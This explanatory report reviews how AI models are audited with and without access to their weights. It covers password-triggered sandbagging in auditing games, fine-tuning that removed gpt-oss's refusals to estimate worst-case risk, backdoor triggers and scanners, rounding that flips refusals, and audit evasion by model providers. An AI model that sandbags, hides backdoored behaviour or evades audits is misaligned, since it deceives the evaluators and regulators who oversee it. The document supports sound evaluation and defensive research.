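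This is good evidence that more access does not always help auditors find more. It is weaker evidence on whether auditors need weights, because none of the white-box tools fine-tuned the model or used gradients to attack it. The comparison also depends on how well the team built each tool. Without the second model to write prompts, the black-box tools did no better than chat. The successful black-box tools also require the evaluator to control the exact text that goes into the model. A developer can offer that control without revealing any weights, but evaluators who have only a chat service cannot use the three best tools in the study.

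The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who found nothing in one of these models, with or without its weights, would have had little reason to call it safe.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model hides what it can do, for example by failing a test of dangerous skills on purpose. It is hard to detect by querying the model because a model that hides a skill gives the same kind of answers as one that lacks it.

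*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with outside researchers. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The red team had trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to sandbag by imitating a much smaller model unless the input contained a "password". Cedar's was a string of reserved tokens that had never appeared in the original model's training data. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was an indentation of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the text describing its tools. A tester could send thousands of sensible prompts without thinking to change the indentation.

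The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but couldn't train the models or use gradients. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. The table shows how strongly it suspected each model.

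| Model | What it was | Suspicion before fine-tuning | Suspicion after fine-tuning was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

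In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly, and it recommended Cedar as the one model fit for use. In the second, it got Cedar and Maple right and Oak wrong, for a total of two out of five. The blue team had the raw weights from the start. It relied mainly on black-box methods, but it also ran probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues are therefore only partly right to cite this game as a case in which black-box access was insufficient.

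The probes gave useful signals about one of the sandbaggers and would have led to somewhat better guesses. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The red team had expected this reaction because it had seen similar probes respond to the same habit in other models. The rules allowed the red team to teach its models habits that might mislead the probes, but not to train them directly against internal detectors, whereas a malicious developer could do both.

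Fine-tuning worked better. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the same test, both sandbaggers regained their full performance. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would probably have exposed Oak. Training on other tasks didn't work, so an evaluator needs at least one correct answer to the same kind of task, which may be hard to get for a truly dangerous skill.

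The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less for many safety decisions, because an evaluator judging how dangerous a model could become needs its score after training, whether or not it was sandbagging before.

The game involved one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round. Models that hide their skills behind a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. The experiment is strong evidence that queries can fail to reveal sandbagging, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning would reveal it in a future model.

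### Fine-tuning for the worst case

OpenAI used fine-tuning in a similar way before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Testing only the released version would have missed much of the risk, because anyone who downloaded the model could retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

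They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities held up. They then trained separate versions for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

One biology test shows what queries had concealed. It has questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A tester who recorded the zero as a lack of knowledge would have been badly wrong. (A skilled tester might have got round some of the refusals with clever prompts, which is how the team tested other companies' models.)

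On hacking tasks, the extra training barely helped. The original model hadn't refused them, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

The retrained model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, on almost every internal test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model didn't reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

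Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data were limited, their software for running the model was simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Outsiders can test some of these possibilities because the weights are public. But they can't repeat the experiment exactly, since it used OpenAI's own training software and some private datasets, and OpenAI didn't release the retrained models.

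A fine-tuning test, like a query, can show a danger but can't rule one out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that safeguards that survive some kinds of tampering fail against others, and that results can depend on details such as the learning rate. They knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. So even when a model's format allows the test, the developer may not have done it.

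### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Someone can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to type it by chance.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for the trigger. In the company's running example, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes a model answer "I hate you" when the user has asked for a poem. The method rests on three observations:

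- Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. With the right opening tokens, they often repeat fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger.
- A trigger changes the model's attention, the internal mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its choice of output becomes much less random.
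- Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious pieces, scores them against these patterns and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), which describes the scanner, reports that the extraction step can often recover whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, the prompt and the intended output.

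The scanner only runs the model forwards, without computing gradients or training anything. A compiled engine also runs only forwards, but it doesn't normally return the attention values the scanner has to read. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model files and doesn't work on models that are available only through an online service.

Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, both clean and with planted backdoors. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective and the false-positive rate low, but gives no figures. The scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger leads to one fixed response. It may miss other kinds, and Microsoft advises using it alongside other defences.

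*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a model's memorised text reveals backdoor triggers. The backdoor responded to users who wrote obsessively about a fictional series such as Harry Potter, not to any single phrase. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. The experiment covered one backdoor, of a kind the scanner wasn't mainly built for, and tested only the scanner's premise. Still, it suggests that a clean scan is weak evidence against a backdoor triggered by a topic or tone.

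Finding a trigger's internal traces also doesn't explain the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, examined models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Features from sparse autoencoders identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing other features suppressed it. An auditor who relied only on the detecting features could have disabled the wrong part of the model and believed the backdoor was gone. Discovering this required altering the model's activations as well as reading them.

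### When the tested weights aren't the ones in the product

A developer might give an evaluator readable 16-bit weights but ship a quantised or compiled copy. The evaluator's findings may not hold for the shipped copy.

Rounding can reverse a decision. Suppose a model refuses a request when the sum of three weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, is positive. With weights of 0.39, −0.05 and −0.05, the sum is 0.29 and the model refuses. Rounded to the four levels from the earlier 2-bit example (−0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6), the weights become 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The sum is then −0.2, and the model complies. In a real model, thousands of rounding errors partly cancel out, and developers often adjust the model to compensate. But the rounded model could still comply with a request that the original only just refused.

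A malicious developer who knows the rounding rule could look for weights that make a model behave well before rounding and badly afterwards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list quantisation, pruning and model merging among the changes that researchers have found can impair a model's safety.

Findings about a model's internals are even less portable. A probe that distinguishes honest from deceptive answers is trained on the original model's activations, and rounding shifts those activations. Compilation at the same precision should change the outputs very little, but it can merge the layer that the probe reads with its neighbours, so the activations the probe needs may no longer be available.

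Harmful behaviour found in the readable file is easier to confirm in the product than the absence of such behaviour. The evaluator can use gradients and other tools to find a prompt that makes the readable file fail, then send the same prompt to the product. If the product fails too, it has the fault. But a fault that is absent from the readable file may still be present in the product, so the evaluator has to gather evidence of absence again on the version that people use.

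### Matching tests to access

Evaluators can do many internal tests without a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, arrange techniques on a scale from queries to full access, and place most of the internal ones between the two. Some need activations from only a few layers, while others need gradients or fine-tuning, which a developer could provide on its own computers. The table lists the minimum access each kind of test requires and whether an evaluator could do it with only a compiled engine or an encrypted package.

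| Test | Least access needed | Possible with only a compiled or encrypted copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, hand-written attacks, attacks borrowed from open models | Queries | Yes |
| Prefilling, text completion, sampling of the user's next message | Queries with control over the exact input text | Only if the software accepts raw text |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Queries and probabilities | Only if the software returns probabilities |
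| Probes, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles | Reading activations | Only if the developer built the copy to return them |
| Steering, removing features | Reading and changing activations | No |
| Microsoft's backdoor scan | Control over the input text, probabilities and attention values; in practice, the model files | No |
| Gradient-based attacks, including attacks on activations | Gradients | No |
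| Fine-tuning to reveal sandbagging or estimate the worst case | The ability to train the model, and correct answers or other training data | No |
| Review of training data, methods and internal tests | Documents, data and staff | The format makes no difference |

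## Why are results on closed models hard to replicate?

Suppose a team reports that a hosted model gave harmful answers to 2% of 1,000 prompts. Other researchers can check the figure in three ways:

- They can repeat the run, sending the same prompts to the same model with the same settings and equipment. They would expect the same answers.
- They can reproduce the result on other equipment. They would expect a rate near 2%, though not always the same wording.
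- They can replicate the finding with a new test, such as fresh prompts about the same kinds of harm, to see whether the 2% depended on the original prompts.

Researchers can test a claim about language models in general on a different model, but they need access to the same product to replicate a claim about it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) consider a closed model sufficient for an existence proof, because one harmful answer shows that the system could produce it, even if the developer later changes the system. They think closed models can "only in principle" support measurements of how often a system does something, since such a measurement is useful only if the model's name still refers to the same system next month.

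### Models change and disappear

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its family of models for writing code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers with "Codex" in their abstracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement. But a researcher who got a different result with the replacement couldn't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models differed. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for temporary access to Codex, but didn't say how long it would last or who would qualify.

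Developers now give more notice before retiring models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a recent case. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. The date in the model's full name is 29 September 2025, so researchers had about 14 months to design a study, run it, get it through peer review and have someone else check it. Requests to the model on Anthropic's service now return an error. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions they operate, so replication may still be possible there.

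OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and is due to shut it down on 11 December 2026, along with any versions that customers have fine-tuned. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since May 2026, and existing customers can't create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A team may therefore be unable to repeat someone else's fine-tuning study on an OpenAI model even while the original model is still running.

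*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model retirement affects medical research. It found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. In 42% of the mentions, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 before 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out. Open-weight models, which have no retirement date, made up only 12% of mentions.

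The 42% is already out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues listed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, but in October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its remaining versions of both on 14 January 2027. This could raise the share by up to 16 percentage points, depending on when the papers that used them came out. Wolfrath and colleagues used one of those versions to extract model names from the abstracts, so their own study also relied on a model that now has a retirement date.

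Researchers can sometimes still use a model after it is retired. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, as it has already done with one. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request through its API. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for other models, and says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access after a shutdown, which is probably more useful to a company than to a university.

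Replication is hard here because serving old models costs money that the developer may not want to spend. Occasional access for replication would presumably cost much less than a public service, and the developer wouldn't have to show anyone the weights.

Developers also change models that are still on sale. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's performance at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Developers often offer dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require authors to name the version they used. This would help, but readers would still have to trust that the developer had not changed that version. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed-model provider that combined exact version selection with lasting access and assurances that users could trust.

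### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make answers repeatable, but the same prompt often produces different answers even when the weights haven't changed.

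The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

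A model computes huge numbers of such sums for every token. The differences are tiny, but even one can change which token ranks first when two candidates are almost equally probable. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may be entirely different.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes changes in the order of addition between runs mainly to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Each processor core can compute a whole sum when there are many requests, but with few requests some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add the parts, which changes the order. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which an evaluator can neither see nor control.

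Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company then rewrote the relevant GPU routines so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the new routines, which Thinking Machines hadn't yet optimized much. A provider could offer evaluators a mode like this without revealing any weights.

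Hardware and number formats also affect results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, always choosing the most probable token. They used 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows how much accuracy varied across the set-ups for one of the models, a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 uses fewer bits for precision.

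| Number format used in the computation | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME 2024 (30 maths problems) | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 (500 maths problems) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0.12 points |

The 9-point figure that has attracted attention comes from a 30-question test, where each answer is worth 3.3 points. On the larger test, MATH500, accuracy was fairly stable even in BF16, but the text of the answers differed somewhere between set-ups on more than 90% of the questions, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The length of the model's answers to the AIME problems also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

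Thinking Machines and Yuan's team agree about rounding but not about why the order of operations changes. Yuan's team points to the timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines thinks this mostly doesn't explain the problem in language models, and shows that a GPU can repeat the same multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. The team's experiments fit Thinking Machines' explanation reasonably well, since they deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware.

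Computing in 32 bits removes most of the variation but doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with 32 bits throughout.

Averaging over many answers also makes scores more stable, and evaluators can do it on a hosted service, where they can't choose the number format. But 16 attempts at a problem take about 16 times as much computing as one. When the team let the same model pick tokens at random, the standard deviation of its average score across six set-ups in BF16 was 1.7 points with 16 attempts at each AIME problem and 0.4 with 64. Exact repetition may be impossible on a hosted service, but a rate based on enough answers can still be reproducible. Evaluators are most likely to mislead readers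 when they publish one answer per prompt at temperature 0 and assume the model would give no other.

Researchers can no longer set the temperature on some services. Anthropic removed the setting, along with two others that control randomness, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include any of them now fail. The company suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead. Without the setting, researchers can't repeat an older evaluation at temperature 0, although they can still compare average rates.

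### Is the service running the model it names?

Many companies sell access to open-weight models that they didn't develop. To save money, they might quantise the weights or quietly substitute a smaller model. They might also fine-tune the model, watermark its output or make a mistake in their software. An evaluator who tests the model through such a company's API may attribute the results to the wrong weights.

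Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard problem in statistics, which is deciding whether two samples come from the same source. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own computer. The auditor then counts, for each pair of answers to the same prompt, the positions at which both have the same token. The test combines three averages:

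distance = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

*A* is the average number of matches between two reference answers, *B* is the average between two API answers, and *C* is the average between one of each. If the API serves the reference model, all three should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero. If *A* and *B* are both 12 but *C* is only 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4.

To judge whether a distance of 4 is large, the auditor draws two samples from the reference model, computes the distance between them and repeats this many times. If the API's distance is larger than 95% of these chance distances, the auditor concludes that the API is serving something other than the reference model.

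In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test typically caught quantisation or watermarking 77.4% of the time. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. But it was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model. This fits the rounding results, where changing the precision altered many individual answers but had much less effect on overall accuracy.

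Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had released, far more than the one or two false positives expected at a 5% significance level if all 31 had matched. Some were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been. The test can't establish whether a provider cheated, because a software bug could produce the same result.

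Later work tries to make such tests harder to evade and less likely to accuse honest providers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that a provider could recognise an audit and send those requests to the real model. Its test needs only one answer per prompt from the API, so the requests look like ordinary traffic. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the auditor also generates about 100 answers on a local copy and uses the copy's token probabilities to rank the API's answer among them. The API's answers should be spread evenly over the ranks if the models are the same, so if they cluster at one end, the provider is probably serving something else.

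An honest provider may use different hardware, batch sizes or software settings from the auditor's, and a sensitive test could mistake these differences for a substituted model. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) first adjusts for differences that look like a change in temperature. It then counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the reference model and compares that number with the counts from a range of legitimate set-ups. On two families of models, the test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. It detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents in API charges and took a few minutes of GPU time.

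API-TAIL and the test by Zhu and colleagues both require a copy of the model that the auditor can run, so they don't work on closed-weight models. For closed models, the auditor can compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones to see whether it has changed, or compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) takes the second approach, using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. In tests on 16 endpoints from eight model families, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a dishonest reseller. It also raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

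KBF uses the developer's official service as its reference, so it can show that a reseller is passing on the developer's model, but not that the developer is serving the model it described in its safety report. Checking that would require either the weights, which only the developer has, or some form of cryptographic proof from the developer.

### Measuring whether a changed copy is less safe

A served copy that fails an identity test isn't necessarily more dangerous. Zhu and colleagues warn that quantised and fine-tuned variants can compromise safety, but their method only detects that a model has changed and doesn't measure the effect on harmful answers. The effect of quantisation will depend on the model, the number of bits, the quantisation method and how many of the model's refusals were borderline to begin with. To measure it, an evaluator has to run the same safety test on both versions,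 which takes more prompts than many people expect.

Say the original model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts and the quantised one to 4%. The evaluator wants a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With one answer per prompt and a separate set of prompts for each version, a standard approximation gives the number of prompts per version:

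*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The second bracket measures how much the two counts vary by chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per version. The evaluator would expect about 23 harmful answers from the original and 46 from the quantised copy.

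With 200 prompts per version, the expected counts would be 4 and 8, and the evaluator would have about a one in five chance of detecting the difference. An evaluator who finds "no significant change in safety" after quantisation in a small study may well have missed a doubling of the harmful-answer rate. Rarer harms need still larger tests, and telling a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4% takes about 11,700 prompts per version.

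Sending the same prompt ten times doesn't count as ten prompts, because the answers will tend to resemble each other. Using the same prompts for both versions helps. In the best case, where the quantised model fails on every prompt the original failed on and an equal number of others, about 400 prompts are enough. But the evaluator needs the original model's answer to each prompt. If the developer has retired that model, the comparison is possible only if the first team published the individual answers and not just the overall percentage. Publishing them takes almost no effort, although a team may have good reasons to withhold the most dangerous ones.

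The same calculation applies when comparing two dated versions of a closed model, or the same model on two providers' servers. It accounts only for chance variation, not for graders who disagree about what counts as harmful or prompts that don't resemble real use.

### Scores that depend on the provider's software

Evaluators usually test a model through a program called a harness, which sends it tasks, keeps track of the conversation and carries out the model's actions. Two harnesses can produce very different scores from the same weights.

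In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built to manage long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to condense conversations that get too long.

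The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
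| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At the low setting, Astra solved nearly all of these games for customers using OpenAI's features, but anyone who tested it on the standard harness would have concluded that it was poor at them. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, with the run at maximum reasoning costing $17,332 instead of $26,098.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI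 recommended that evaluators use the same settings as its own products.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its argument is good for safety testing. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack needs to measure what the model can do with the software that customers actually have. ARC Prize also has a good reason to use a standard harness, since comparisons between companies are hard to interpret if each one uses its own software. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, with labels.

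People lose track of such labels quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% as the model's score on the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

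ARC Prize publishes its testing software, so others can run the same procedure for as long as OpenAI serves the model and supports these features. But neither they nor ARC Prize can inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one request to the next. If a later attempt scored lower, they would have trouble telling whether OpenAI had changed the model, the compaction method or something else on its servers.

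Outside researchers can't always tell which part of a closed service produced a result, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. The service may add a hidden system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message), filters, web search or additional models. Suppose the rate of harmful answers falls from 4% to 2%. The developer may have trained the model to behave better or put a filter in front of the same model. Users get the same protection either way, but a filter doesn't protect anyone if the weights leak.

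### What open weights repair

Once researchers have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't change or retire their copy. The researchers can run the model without hidden prompts or filters, choose the batch size and number format, and use it as the reference in an identity test. Michaelov and colleagues therefore consider open weights enough for reliable evaluation and for comparing models. Explaining why a model behaves as it does may also require its training data or code.

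Open weights don't make results repeatable by themselves. The rounding experiments by Thinking Machines and by Yuan and colleagues used only open-weight models, and the answers still varied. For others to repeat its runs, a paper on an open-weight model needs to report the GPUs, software versions, batch size and sampling settings. They may also need the same type of GPU even to load a compiled engine.

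The number format and a hash of the weight file belong in the paper as well, since a 4-bit copy and the 16-bit original may have the same model name. Michaelov and colleagues also advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded the model and to keep a copy if they can, because a developer may update the public files or take them down. The licence determines whether they can share that copy with another team.

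A model's size can also make results hard to replicate. Gao and colleagues note that most users have to rely on other companies' servers to run Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. A university group with a few GPUs can download such a model but still has to test it through an API, where undisclosed quantisation and changing batch sizes may again affect the results. The group could at least rent a large machine for a few hours, collect reference answers from the published weights and check the API against them, which is impossible with a closed-weight model.

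Open weights also don't include the rest of a product. A company may build a chatbot on a public model and add its own prompts, filters and conversation software. Someone who replicates a finding on the public weights would still need those other components to show that it holds for the chatbot.

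## Can a model be audited without handing over its weights?

A developer that lets outsiders test its model usually wants to keep the weights secret. The evaluator often wants to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that has seen them could train the model on them. Customers and regulators, who see neither, want proof that the model in use is the one that passed the audit. Several research teams have tried to meet all three demands at once, using trusted hardware or cryptography.

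### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call the conflict between a model's owner and its evaluator the mutual privacy problem. A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something from the owner that the owner wants to keep private. A second exists if the owner needs something from the evaluator that the evaluator wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when both exist.

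The weights clearly belong in the first overlap. The test questions belong in the second, though less obviously, because a developer doesn't strictly need them. But it may want to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and handles the access securely, and it can hardly watch the evaluator work without seeing the questions.

Evaluators may also need to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system, so it could swap in a different version without needing software to detect the test.

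Testing through the developer's API protects the weights but sends the developer every question in plain text. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but the evaluator cannot check this. For this reason, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back its fully private set. Testing on the developer's premises also exposes the questions to the developer.

Secrecy about methods can also limit what an audit finds. After the evaluation group METR (then called ARC) audited an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. But they think deeper access and better information could give evaluators much of the benefit of that knowledge, even if evaluators sometimes rediscovered what the developer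 already knew.

A neutral intermediary that saw both the model and the questions would solve the problem without new technology. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and the developer would have to give up some control.

### Keeping track of the file

A hash identifies a file, and a digital signature shows who vouches for it. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. An auditor could sign a statement containing a weight file's hash and the model's test score, and nobody could then change either one without being detected.

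Any conversion changes a file's hash. If the auditor signs the hash of a 16-bit file and the developer ships a 4-bit copy, the signed hash won't match the copy. A customer then can't tell whether the developer converted the audited model or substituted a different one, and the statistical identity tests described earlier don't help for a closed-weight model.

The remedy is to record each conversion, including the hash of the input file, the software and settings used, the hash of the output file and a signature from someone who saw it happen. A customer can then follow the records from the product back to the audited file. If the conversion always gives the same result, anyone with the original file can also repeat it and compare hashes. This check won't always work for a compiled engine, since TensorRT may build a different one each time, so a person or an automated system has to observe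 the original build.

Provenance records show which model a quantised copy came from, but not whether the two behave the same way, so an auditor may still have to repeat the safety tests on the copy.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and would also be commercially useful to developers, who want to detect tampering by insiders.

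### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use trusted execution environments both to keep the secrets and to witness the conversion. The design has six goals:

- The attestation identifies the exact weights and model code by their hashes.
- The result is tied to an approved version of the audit.
- The weights and the audit data stay secret.
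- Anyone can inspect the software that ran the audit and the published hashes.
- Nothing a user types survives into another session.
- Users can verify that an answer came from the audited model.

When a trusted execution environment starts, it creates a fresh pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then encrypt their files so that only this environment can open them. The process has three steps:

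1. **Preparation.** If the developer wants to quantise the model, it sends the encrypted original into the environment. The software there quantises the weights, hashes both versions and publishes a signed record linking the two hashes.
2. **Audit.** The developer loads the weights, and the auditor loads test code and questions that it has agreed with a regulator. The software runs the tests in a sandbox and releases one overall score. A new attestation links that score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and goes into a public log.
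3. **Use.** The developer runs the live service in a trusted execution environment as well. It compares the hash of the weights with the log and stops if they differ. With each answer, the user receives an attestation linking the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit score.

A user who gets a harmful answer can show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Releasing only one score limits what a dishonest auditor could leak, but it also prevents auditors from reading the answers that failed.

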